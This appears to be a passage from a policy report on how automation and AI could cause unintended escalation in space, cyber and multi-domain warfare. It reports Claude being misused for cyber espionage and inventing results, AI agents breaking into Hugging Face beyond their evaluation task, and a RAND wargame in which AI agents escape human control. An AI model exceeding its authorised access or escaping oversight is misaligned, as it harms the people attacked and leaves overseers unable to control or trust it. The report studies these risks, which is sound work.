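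### China's complaint about Starlink

China's space station, with astronauts aboard, twice had to avoid Starlink satellites in 2021. China reported in its *Note verbale dated 3 December 2021* (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, 2021) that Starlink-1095 had descended from about 555 kilometres to 382, close to the station's altitude, before the first encounter on 1 July. On 21 October, Starlink-2305 was changing its orbit continuously, and the station moved again because, China said, the satellite's "manoeuvre strategy was unknown".

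The United States replied in January 2022 that its military had not found a significant probability of collision in either case. It also said it knew of no attempt by China to make contact before the complaint. A Chinese spokesman said officials had sent several emails and received no answer. He added that the United States had no right to set the threshold for an emergency by itself (Zhao, 2022, *China hits back at US after satellite near-misses*).

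The Space Review reports that the astrophysicist Jonathan McDowell confirmed both encounters from public tracking data. He found that the October pass would have been within a kilometre if the station had not moved. In July, Starlink-1095 also seems to have made a small avoidance manoeuvre at about the same time as the station, apparently without either operator telling the other. Uncoordinated moves like these can put two satellites back on a collision course, though these did no harm.

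Both governments may have been right about the risk. Someone who knows a satellite's planned path can calculate that it will miss by a kilometre and that a collision is very unlikely, while someone who doesn't has to allow for many possible paths, some of which end in a collision. China's uncertainty was therefore a good reason to move the station, even if SpaceX's software would have prevented a collision.

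China waited five months after the first encounter to complain, so it evidently did not treat the encounter as an attack. In February 2022 China began publishing the station's orbit every day. In December 2025 a SpaceX executive complained in turn that a satellite from a Chinese launch had passed within 200 metres of a Starlink satellite without coordination. New satellites are a particular problem because the American squadron can take from a day to several weeks to catalogue them and start checking them for collisions.

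### Inspection, repair or attack

A satellite may deliberately approach another to photograph it, refuel it or tow it away, and the same equipment could damage it. *RPO Activities* (Samson, 2026) lists other possible purposes, including listening to the target's signals, jamming them or releasing an object at high speed. The target's owner may not know which purpose is intended until the satellite acts.

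Distance is a poor measure of the danger one satellite poses to another. A satellite 100 kilometres behind another on nearly the same orbit may need very little fuel to catch up, while one that passes a few kilometres away at 10 kilometres a second may be unable to return and stay nearby. Samson argues that the change in speed a satellite needs to reach its target can matter more than its current distance. A simple exclusion zone like those that ships use would therefore work badly in space. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, also found no explicit legal duty to announce an approach or keep a minimum distance.

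The three main space powers all make such approaches:

| Country | Recent operations |
|---|---|
| United States | Surveillance satellites approached the Chinese satellites TJS-15, TJS-16 and TJS-17 |
| Russia | Three satellites launched in February 2025 made approaches of under a kilometre; in May 2026 four military satellites moved close to a Western commercial radar satellite that Ukraine uses |
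| China | SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way in 2022, then docked with SJ-25 in 2025, probably to test refuelling |

The information on American approaches comes from *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026), which summarizes a yearly survey by the Secure World Foundation, an American research group. Most of the Russian and Chinese details come from the U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* (2026). The fact sheet covers only those two countries, so someone who read it alone would think that only America's rivals make such approaches.

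Officials can also describe a rival's manoeuvres in alarming terms. In 2025 US Space Force officials said that five Chinese satellites had been "dogfighting", a word for close combat between fighter aircraft. Raju objects that all five belonged to China and that nothing showed they were preparing for combat. But China had explained little about what they were doing, which made it easier to assume the worst.

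The Secure World Foundation found no evidence that American missions of this type had damaged or disabled any satellite, although it relied on public sources and many of the missions are secret. Such encounters could become riskier with "bodyguard" satellites, which France, Germany, India and Japan are building or considering to protect valuable satellites. If a bodyguard could ram or jam an approaching satellite without human approval, a harmless inspection might start a fight. Two such bodyguards could also react to each other, as in a flash war.

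### When a satellite fails

A satellite that suddenly stops working may have broken down, hit a piece of debris or been damaged by a solar storm. An enemy may also have jammed it, blinded its camera with a laser or hacked it. In March 2021 the Chinese satellite Yunhai-1 02 shed fragments for no obvious reason. In August the astronomer Jonathan McDowell noticed a new entry in the American catalogue of space objects, indicating that a piece of a Russian rocket launched in 1996 had hit the satellite. Five months would be far too long to wait for an explanation in a crisis.

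The timing of a satellite's failure can make it look deliberate. Suppose a country has 200 important satellites, each with a 2 per cent chance per year of failing suddenly from natural causes. It would lose about four a year, so about one in 14 week-long crises would include a failure that nobody caused. Officials who believed an attack was likely might well mistake the failure for the start of one, particularly if the satellite was designed to warn of missile launches. Some satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which makes such a mistake more dangerous.

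Natural events can also cause several failures at once. In February 2022 a solar storm heated the upper atmosphere and made it denser, and the added drag brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites. Forecasters can see the effects of such a storm in other data, which helps to rule out an attack, but an enemy could choose to strike during one.

Samson and Brett found that in actual wars, countries have so far used only non-destructive means against satellites, such as jamming. Such attacks avoid debris and leave room to back down, but they are also harder to tell from faults, because a jammed satellite may work normally again as soon as the jamming stops.

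### Interceptors with minutes to fire

Golden Dome, the missile defence that President Trump ordered in January 2025, may include interceptors in orbit. These would hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning and before it can release warheads and decoys. For a long-range missile this phase lasts about three to five minutes.

Every second that a person spends deciding is a second less for the interceptor to travel. Suppose that a missile burns for 180 seconds and the sensors need 60 to detect and track it, which leaves the interceptor 120. If an officer takes 30 seconds to approve the shot, only 90 remain, and an interceptor flying at constant speed can reach only three-quarters as far. The area it can cover shrinks with the square of that distance, so covering the same area takes

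(120 ÷ 90)² ≈ 1.8

times as many interceptors. Half a minute of human judgement would add nearly 80 per cent to a fleet that, according to Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, may already have to number in the thousands. The pressure to automate therefore comes from the budget as well as from the missile's speed.

Patrick Biltgen of Booz Allen Hamilton called the human "the weak point in the loop" and said that "full auto mode" might sometimes be necessary (SpaceNews, *Pentagon's Golden Dome puts AI at the center of missile defense architecture*, 2025). His colleague Dan Wald told Defense One (2025) that people could move from approving each shot to supervising the system. But in a boost-phase defence, a supervisor might have only a few seconds to stop a mistaken shot. Booz Allen sells AI to the military, and neither man was announcing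 government policy.

No such system exists yet, and it may never be built. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports that Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, now says the United States will not produce the orbital interceptors unless they are affordable and can be made in large numbers. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that twelve contractors have passed a first round of ground tests and that flight tests begin in 2027. The first stage of Golden Dome mostly connects existing defences. The Pentagon wants that stage working by the summer of 2028 and the whole system finished in 2035.

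The programme's deputy director said in November 2026 that the command software had passed several tests "with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) notes that details are hard to obtain. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests checked that the software would not respond to harmless launches. The cost is also uncertain. Guetlein puts it at $185 billion, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system meeting all of Trump's aims would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years.

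In its first minutes, a rocket carrying a satellite looks much like a missile. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, and after some minutes officers saw that the rocket was not heading for Russia. A boost-phase interceptor might have had to fire before the rocket's path was clear.

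China aims to make 140 orbital launches in 2026, and Russia made 17 in 2025. If an interceptor system were always on and mistook one in every 1,000 such launches for an attack, it would fire at a harmless rocket about once every six years. Some of those rockets carry astronauts. Shooting one down would be an attack on another country's spacecraft, possibly over that country's territory, so this kind of missile defence could start a conflict in a way that a ship's defensive gun could not.

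The United States could reduce the risk by turning on automatic firing only in a crisis and by excluding known launch sites, but China also launches satellites from trucks and ships. Exempting every rocket heading for orbit would also exempt weapons that travel through orbit. In 1967 the Soviet Union deployed a weapon that would enter orbit and approach the United States from the south, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute (2026) describes how Russia has revived the idea.

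Interceptors that can hit a missile might also be able to hit a satellite, so China and Russia could see the fleet as a threat to their satellites. In a crisis, they might feel pressure to destroy the fleet before the United States could use it.

### What can make space more stable

Better tracking helps with almost all of these problems. If several countries can see that debris hit a satellite, the satellite's owner has less reason to blame a rival. Samson argues that tracking can also help verify what a satellite did and make an approach seem less threatening. Golden Dome's sensors might help even if the interceptors are never built, since they could show sooner that a rocket was heading for orbit. But shared data has to be accurate, and SpaceX reports that some operators have supplied physically implausible paths, which an automatic system might use to steer a satellite.

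Having many cheap satellites can also reduce tension in a crisis. Losing one of five missile-warning satellites could leave a dangerous gap, while losing one of 500 would hardly matter. In a fleet of 10,000 with the same 2 per cent yearly failure rate, about four satellites would fail in an ordinary week. Staff would be used to failures and have little reason to treat a single one as an attack. An enemy would also gain less from destroying a few satellites.

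Having many satellites does not protect a network against a fault they all share. On 24 July 2025 a software failure in Starlink's core network, not an attack, cut off users around the world for about two and a half hours, and Ukrainian forces lost their connections along the whole front. A similar failure in a military network during a crisis could leave commanders unable to use it even if thousands of its satellites still worked.

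Almost all satellites are uncrewed, so governments may react to losing one as mildly as the players in Lin-Greenberg's wargames reacted to losing a drone. The comparison is weaker for satellites that a country relies on to detect a nuclear attack. Debris from a destroyed satellite can also endanger people. When Russia blew up one of its own satellites in November 2021, it created about 1,500 trackable pieces of debris and put the crews of the International Space Station and the Chinese station at risk.

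A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable even a very large fleet of satellites. In 1962 radiation from high-altitude nuclear tests damaged several satellites, including Telstar 1, an early communications satellite. The Space Force says that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Using it would also threaten Russian and Chinese satellites, so Russia is unlikely to use it in response to a minor incident. Its use is more plausible if the Russian government already believes it is losing a war.

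## Automation in cyber operations

Cyber operations use code to spy on or damage someone else's systems. Governments can use them to disable satellites, power grids and command networks by breaking into the computers that run them. They are probably the easiest military activity to automate, because the weapon, the defence and the target are all software. Cyber operations have rarely led to fighting so far, but people ran almost all of them by hand, and AI can now do most of the work.

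### What can run without people

To break into a network, an attacker has to choose a target, map its computers, find a weakness, get in, use stolen passwords to reach more of the network, and copy data or cause damage. In September 2025 Anthropic caught a group using its model Claude for most of these steps. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese state sponsored the group, which tried to break into about 30 companies and government agencies and succeeded with a handful.

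People chose the targets, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. A person had to approve breaking in, using stolen passwords inside a network, and taking data out. In one sequence Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. An operator who spent ten minutes on each intrusion every four hours could supervise 24 at once, but would know very little about any of the networks.

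Claude sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its output. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but models have improved since then. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI available by April 2026 put offensive skills within reach of far more people than 2025 models had. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a leading model can now carry out every step of an attack on a real network by itself. Booz Allen profits from alarm about cyberattacks, but its finding fits RAND's.

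Much of cyber defence is also automated already. Software blocks suspicious traffic, disconnects infected computers from a network and installs patches. AI can also look for unknown flaws and write patches for them.

### Blocking an attack and striking back

Blocking an attack changes only the defender's own network, and if software blocks a connection by mistake, somebody cannot log in. A mistaken counter-strike is more serious because it disables or damages computers that belong to someone else, and it may be an attack on another country.

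Automatic counter-strikes are likely to hit the wrong target because attackers seldom use their own computers. They hijack other people's, often thousands at a time, and attack from those. An attack might come from 1,000 hijacked computers in 40 countries, some of them in hospitals. A program that traced the attack perfectly and disabled every computer it came from would hit 1,000 innocent owners and leave the attacker unharmed. A government or criminal group could also provoke one country's automatic counter-strike against another by routing an attack through the second country.

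In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, said that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could strike back automatically. He objected that it could hit bystanders. The agency never confirmed that the program existed. Even operations that people plan can hit bystanders. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that when the American military shut down an extremist web forum in 2008, it accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

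### Code that spreads beyond its target

On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that copied itself between computers and made their data unrecoverable. They aimed it at Ukraine and spread it through accounting software that many businesses there used. Foreign companies with Ukrainian offices also used the software, and within hours NotPetya had spread through their internal networks to the rest of the world. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers. NotPetya also spread back to Russia, where it reached the state oil company Rosneft.

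The White House later put the total damage at more than $10 billion but did not publish a calculation, so the figure is rough. Five of the worst-hit companies alone reported losses of about $2 billion.

The NotPetya malware used no AI, but nobody chose its victims once it had been released. If a program infects 300 organisations and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of passing it abroad, there is about a 95 per cent chance that it will spread to another country.

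An attacker can limit the harm from code that spreads beyond its target by restricting what the code can damage. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, to the United States and Israel. Borghard and Lonergan (2019) point out in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* that it turned up on computers around the world but caused destruction only at the Natanz plant, because its makers had tailored it to the equipment there.

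AI could strengthen or weaken this kind of restraint. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes "agentic implants", small AI models that sit on a compromised computer and make decisions without outside guidance. Such a model might detect that it had reached a hospital and stop. It might also misidentify its location, an error that is less likely when malware checks for a fixed list of equipment, and its owner might be unable to recall it.

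NotPetya did more economic damage than many airstrikes. Some of that damage was in NATO countries, but none of them responded with force. The United States and Britain took nearly eight months to blame Russia publicly. The United States then imposed sanctions, and in 2020 it charged six Russian officers. The delay and the absence of any known deaths probably helped prevent a military response.

### Spying that looks like preparation for an attack

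The second route to unintended escalation is misreading an intrusion, which can happen without any malfunction. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argued that governments break into rivals' networks partly to defend themselves, since this is a good way to learn what a rival is planning. But a rival that finds the intruder cannot easily tell whether it came to spy or to prepare an attack, because both require the same access. If the rival responds by breaking into more networks itself, each government's efforts to protect itself make the other feel more threatened.

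In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) consider how, in a crisis between the United States and China, one government could mistake the other's spying for preparation for an attack. It might then attack first, with cyber weapons or missiles. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) worries most about intrusions into the systems that control nuclear weapons.

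A similar mistake happened in February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq over weapons inspections. Intruders broke into American military computers, and some of their traffic passed through the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected Iraq. Investigators soon found that the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been advising them.

Automation could make it common for a country to discover a cyber intrusion during a crisis. If a country finds one intrusion a year in its military command networks, the chance that it finds one during a two-week crisis is about 4 per cent. If AI helps rivals break in more often and defenders detect more intrusions, so that the country finds 50 a year, the chance rises to about 85 per cent. Officials who see 50 intrusions a year may react more calmly to each one, though perhaps not during a crisis.

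Investigators may also lose a clue to the intruder's purpose. Code tailored to particular industrial equipment, as Stuxnet was, is good evidence that somebody planned sabotage. A general-purpose AI agent sent to read files may be equally able to delete them, so a defender who found one would learn much less about what the intruder intended.

So far, discovering an intruder has not led to war. In 2024 American agencies said Chinese hackers had spent years inside the networks of power, water and transport companies so that they could disrupt these services in a future conflict. The United States treated this as preparation for an attack rather than spying, but did not respond with force.

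### The record of restraint

In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about a third, drew a cyber response within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. Few responses were more severe than the original attack. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* extends the data to 2020 and covers 433 incidents, of which 61 per cent were espionage. None scored above six on a ten-point scale of severity, where ten means mass death.

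Governments sometimes use a cyber operation in place of a more destructive attack. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in 2015, a wave of traffic knocked Turkish banks and government websites offline. Valeriano and Jensen thought this was much better than Russian missiles hitting Turkish bases. In 2019, Trump also chose cyberattacks over airstrikes against Iran.

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, Lonergan and Lonergan (2023) reached a similar conclusion from the history of American rivalry with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. (Erica Lonergan published the 2019 article under the name Borghard.) They found little sign that spying campaigns had caused escalation, which is direct evidence against the cybersecurity dilemma, at least outside a severe crisis.

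These data include only operations that somebody discovered and made public. *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (2026) adds that researchers rarely measure escalation by transparent rules that others can repeat. The sample is also too small to rule out a rare disaster. By the rule of thumb used earlier for testing, 433 incidents without a war show only that the chance per incident is probably below 3 ÷ 433, or 0.7 per cent. At about 20 incidents a year, that would still allow a war every seven years. The true risk is surely far lower, but the evidence for that has to come from how these operations work and how people respond to them.

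The best-known evidence on public opinion comes from an experiment that Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider described on the political science site Good Authority. They asked almost 1,100 Americans to read about an imaginary attack on the country's infrastructure, varying the method and the harm. When the attack killed thousands, 55 per cent supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was conventional, 62 per cent if it was nuclear and 42 per cent if it was a cyberattack. *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought* (Marks, 2019) reports that many respondents also opposed digital retaliation, often because they feared that the United States would suffer more in a long cyber conflict.

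A president who wanted to strike might consider 42 per cent enough. Kreps and Schneider also accept that people may have been unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands. If so, a real one could remove the difference. Leal and Musgrave (2023) found in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* that Americans do support retaliation in kind.

Other experiments have found restraint among both wargame players and the public. Benjamin Jensen and David Banks (The Monkey Cage, 2018) ran wargames in which military officers and students responded to a dispute in the South China Sea. The players rarely chose offensive cyber operations. In a matching survey of 800 people, 52 per cent chose to de-escalate and 18 per cent chose a cyberattack.

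### What changes when AI runs the operation

Borghard and Lonergan gave four reasons why cyber operations are poor tools for escalation. AI affects some of them much more than others.

The first restraint is that a government in a crisis may have no suitable attack ready. Getting into a well-protected network can take months, and the defender can close the security gap in minutes. If preparation takes six months and the crisis lasts two weeks, leaders can use only the access they already have. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyber operations have not had large effects, and that AI will ease the shortage. This restraint is therefore probably already weakening. It should last longer for networks with no connection to the internet, because an attacker may need a human agent to reach them.

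Commanders also hold back when they are unsure what an attack will do. AI might improve their forecasts, but it might also give them false confidence, as Claude's invented passwords could have done. An operation meant to cut power to one base could then black out a city.

Governments also hold back from cyberattacks because an attack reveals the software flaw it uses, and the victim's repairs may end years of spying. An attacker whose AI can find another flaw by the next day has less reason to save the first one.

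Borghard and Lonergan argued that cyberattacks seldom do enough damage for states to retaliate with military force. Their argument depends on the amount of damage, not on whether a person or a machine runs the operation, so it should still hold for automated spying and brief disruption. It gives little reason to expect restraint after a large attack that kills people.

The older findings therefore apply fairly well to AI-run spying but poorly to an ambitious AI-run attack during a crisis. Healey and Jervis (2020) already doubted that evidence from quiet periods would hold in a crisis, even with people in charge. They argued that cyber operations can reduce tensions in relative peace but increase them when war seems close.

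The risk of war also depends on the number of operations, as it does with drone patrols. If AI made incidents ten times as common, and each was as likely to lead to war as before, the risk of war would rise about tenfold.

Threats may also work less well against software. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a wargame, Tantalus, with 1,090 players in 394 games. Players chose an action, heard any threats from their rivals, and could then change their minds. Threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as planned conventional ones, though players seldom thought of using them against cyberattacks. But a threat works only if someone can still cancel the operation, so warning a government will not stop an AI agent that it has already released and cannot reach.

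### Not knowing who attacked

Investigators try to identify who carried out an intrusion by comparing the attackers' code, servers, working hours and habits with those of known groups. An AI agent can work around the clock, so its hours may not reveal its operators' time zone. The group that Anthropic caught relied mostly on freely available tools, which reveal little about their user. Attackers can also plant false clues, as Russian hackers did when they disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics using code that pointed to North Korea.

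An attacker's use of commercial AI can help investigators, however. Anthropic could study the group's activity because the group was using Anthropic's service. An attacker who runs a downloadable model on private computers leaves no record with an AI company.

Even a state that correctly identifies who attacked it may not know whether anyone ordered the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a non-military evaluation. If a government's AI agents similarly broke into a rival's military network, the government could truthfully deny ordering the intrusion, but the rival would have little reason to believe it.

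*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, "Robot Insurgency", that tested how American decision-makers might handle this sort of doubt. It ran four times from spring 2025, with about 50 players in all, including current and former officials, acting as the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

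Players who considered China the attacker called the attack an act of war and wanted to block Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI had escaped human control, they thought the United States would need China's help within days to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. The US government could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

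In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A government that had moved against China in the first week would have threatened a country it now badly needed. Players also said fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses, so they would be under pressure to act before they knew whom to blame.

RAND designed the exercise to explore a loss of control over AI, so it does not show how likely one is. The published account does not give the number of players who would have moved against China. It does show that experienced people considered the attacker's identity the main thing they needed to know, though they might not learn it in time.

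Doubt about who carried out a cyberattack can also restrain a government. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that Americans were more willing to support retaliation when both political parties agreed on who was responsible. Without that agreement, a president might find it easier to wait.

### Defence that does not depend on blame

Some of the RAND players' preferred measures made sense whoever had attacked, such as strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing ways to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" responses. Automated defence has the same advantage, because software can block an attack or repair a flaw without knowing who is attacking. If the attack fails, leaders have less to avenge and more time to investigate.

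Automated systems show promise at finding and repairing software flaws. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, they found 54 flaws planted in widely used software and repaired 43. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to favour attackers in the near term and sees more potential for defence later. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) finds no single answer to which side AI will favour, partly because attackers and defenders have so many different goals. It also warns that AI components are often vulnerable themselves, so installing them gives attackers something new to break into.

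Better defence could also make a crisis more dangerous, because it keeps out spies as well as saboteurs. A government that suddenly loses access to a rival's networks during a crisis may fear that the rival is hiding preparations for war. In the CSIS wargame, players who knew less about their rival's AI chose stronger attacks in the final round. Fixing security flaws steadily in peacetime would alarm rivals less than rushing to fix them after a crisis has begun.

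## How fighting in several domains at once changes the risk

In a war between major powers, cyberattacks would probably accompany fighting at sea, in the air and in orbit. Armed forces increasingly coordinate all of these through shared data networks. For example, a satellite can find a target, software can match it to a weapon, and a ship or aircraft whose crew never saw the target can fire at it. These links give commanders more ways to check a report and to respond without killing anyone. They also let an error or an attack in one domain affect what people and weapons do in another.

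### From the sensor to the weapon

In 2020 the US Army tested such a chain in the Arizona desert. Satellites photographed targets, a ground station in Washington State processed the images, and software in Arizona recommended which weapon should fire. Army leaders said the process took under 20 seconds, down from about 20 minutes.

The Pentagon wants to link all its services, and some allies, in this way through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a collection of connected programs rather than a single network. In February 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said a first basic version was ready. The Maven Smart System does much of the same work. According to The Nation (2026), Maven began as a tool for finding militant hideouts that Predator drones could attack.

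The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese forces describes a similar concept, "multi-domain precision warfare". Software would search large amounts of data for weak points in an opponent's forces, and Chinese units in several domains would strike those points together. Outsiders know little about how much of this system exists. Chinese military writers see modern war as a contest between whole systems, which one side can win by cutting the links between the other's forces, without sinking most of its ships.

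Attacks on these connections would probably come early. NSI's *The Role of Nuclear-Conventional Intermingling on State Decision-making* argues that each side in a crisis will consider hacking the other's command systems or interfering with its satellites, because other countries would not see the attack and a limited or reversible one would bring a military advantage at what seems an acceptable risk.

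A joint network can spread a false report as quickly as a true one. According to the Hoover Institution's *The Selection Problem*, the hard part of a war over Taiwan would be choosing among targets, because China could fill the sea with militia boats, ferries and merchant ships carrying hidden missiles. Suppose image software labels an ordinary ferry as a missile carrier. The label appears on the shared map, and a patrol aircraft goes to look. Its crew see a ship of the right size in the right place and report a missile carrier. Meanwhile, an allied headquarters copies the first entry into its own database, and the copy comes back over the network as an allied report. The network now holds three matching reports that all stem from one mislabelled image.

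Say that one such ship in ten really carries missiles, and that a report of missiles is five times as likely for a real carrier as for a ferry. One report raises the odds from 1:9 to 5:9, which is a probability of 36 per cent. Software that treats the three reports as independent multiplies the odds by five each time:

1/9 × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 13.9

Odds of 13.9 to 1 equal a probability of 93 per cent. An officer who would have refused to fire at 36 per cent may well approve the attack at 93 per cent, even though nobody has learned much since the first picture.

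Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. A related error helped take the United States into the Vietnam War. On the night of 4 August 1964, two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported an attack by torpedo boats that almost certainly never took place. Intercepted North Vietnamese messages seemed to confirm it, but Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later concluded that the messages described other events, including a real clash two days earlier. President Johnson ordered airstrikes within hours, and Congress authorised wider force on 7 August. His officials had drafted a similar resolution that spring, so the error may have been more an opportunity to act than the reason for acting.

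A joint network could also expose the mistake about the ferry. A harbour record or a satellite with a different kind of sensor would add new evidence, as long as the software tracks where each report came from. Keating reports that after the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir upgraded Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making recommendations.

Even when software has the right target, it can choose a weapon that alarms the other side. Keating's Vox article *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) gives an example from Stephen Herzog, who studies nuclear proliferation. The United States tries to hit a Chinese target with a conventionally armed long-range missile, but the launch fails. The software then picks a weapon on a submarine just off the Chinese coast. China now has seconds instead of minutes to decide whether it is under nuclear attack. Unless the designers included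 China's warning time in the calculation, the software would treat the submarine simply as the faster option.

### Attacks on shared satellites, networks and bases

Herzog's example is dangerous because the same kinds of missile and submarine can carry nuclear weapons. Nuclear and non-nuclear forces are "entangled" when they share satellites, sensors, networks or bases. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, and in January 2020 they helped warn American troops in Iraq of an Iranian attack. SIPRI notes that Russia's Iskander launchers can fire nuclear or conventional missiles. Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that some Chinese missile bases are responsible for both nuclear and non-nuclear brigades (2018).

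Acton thinks that China, Russia and the United States all plan to attack such targets in a conventional war. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) points out that these attacks would also weaken the victim's control of its nuclear weapons, whatever the attacker intended.

If China blinded an American early-warning satellite to stop it from helping American ships shoot down conventional missiles, American officers might think China was preparing a nuclear strike. Acton calls this mistake "misinterpreted warning" in *Escalation through Entanglement*. Even if the officers read China's intentions correctly, they might feel pressure to escalate. American missile defences would work less well in a nuclear war without the satellite, so some officers might want to destroy Chinese nuclear missiles while the defences could still intercept those that survived. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation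 window". A country with a small arsenal might instead fear losing its ability to retaliate unless it launched soon.

It is less obvious than it seems that sharing makes each attack more alarming. Suppose that American officers put the chance that China is preparing a nuclear strike at 1 per cent, and that China would blind the warning satellites before nine such strikes in ten. If the satellites were useful only against nuclear missiles, China would have little reason to attack them in a conventional war. Say that it would do so 1 per cent of the time. The chance that an attack on the satellites means a nuclear strike is coming is then

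(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

If the satellites also help in conventional fighting, China might attack them in half of all conventional wars. The same calculation then gives just under 2 per cent, so an attack on a shared satellite is much weaker evidence of a coming nuclear strike. But officers would face such attacks in about half of all wars instead of one in 50, and each time they would have to stay calm without the satellites they rely on for warning.

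The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* takes a more relaxed view, noting that countries have attacked weapons that can carry nuclear warheads without causing a nuclear war. It suggests that using the same weapons for nuclear and conventional missions might even protect them, because leaders may decide that attacking them is too risky. The war in Ukraine partly supports this. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Ukraine has repeatedly attacked bases for nuclear-capable bombers. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could hardly mistake these attacks for the first stage of a nuclear strike. Russia did revise its nuclear doctrine later in 2024, and SIPRI's researchers note that the new version explicitly includes uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that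 might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons.

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has also warned that China's mixing of nuclear and conventional forces could lead to inadvertent escalation, but she doubts that new technology is usually the main cause. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), she examined three Cold War cases and found little sign that technology by itself had driven escalation that people could otherwise have avoided. In the 1980s, for example, better sonar and quieter submarines made it easier for the US Navy to hunt Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles, but admirals chose to plan on doing so during a conventional war.

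If Talmadge is right, governments could avoid much of the danger by leaving shared systems alone, whatever software they own. But three cases is a small sample, and none involved machines that can choose their own targets.

### Finding hidden missiles and submarines

Nuclear-armed states hide missiles on lorries and in submarines so that they can retaliate after an attack. AI could help a rival find these missiles by searching satellite images and sonar recordings for faint signs of them, and a joint network could send their positions to a weapon sooner. The time saved matters a great deal because the search area grows with the square of the delay. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres after half an hour, but within only a ninth of that area after ten minutes.

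The attacker would still have to destroy nearly every launcher. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying all of them is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

if the country has ten launchers, but only 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015 if it has 40. Real results would not be independent, since one good type of decoy might fool the software everywhere, while one stolen timetable might reveal every launcher.

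SIPRI's researchers likewise expect large, varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, while smaller forces such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. They think concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. China and India have stored warheads apart from missiles, which leaves time to discover a mistake, but better tracking gives them a reason to stop. If Horowitz is right about second-strike confidence, better tracking could also make both countries less careful with automation.

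*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that non-nuclear weapons might be able to cripple a retaliatory strike, which once took nuclear weapons. A government could also threaten a rival's nuclear forces without meaning to. A navy that sends large numbers of underwater drones to hunt ordinary submarines may find the ones carrying nuclear missiles as well, and the rival would not know that the navy had found them by accident.

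The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence and argues that AI may raise all three at once. A rival's better tracking increases the threat, reliance on one shared network makes nuclear forces more vulnerable, and less time to respond could make the consequences worse. If each factor rose by 20 per cent, the risk would rise by 73 per cent (1.2³ ≈ 1.73).

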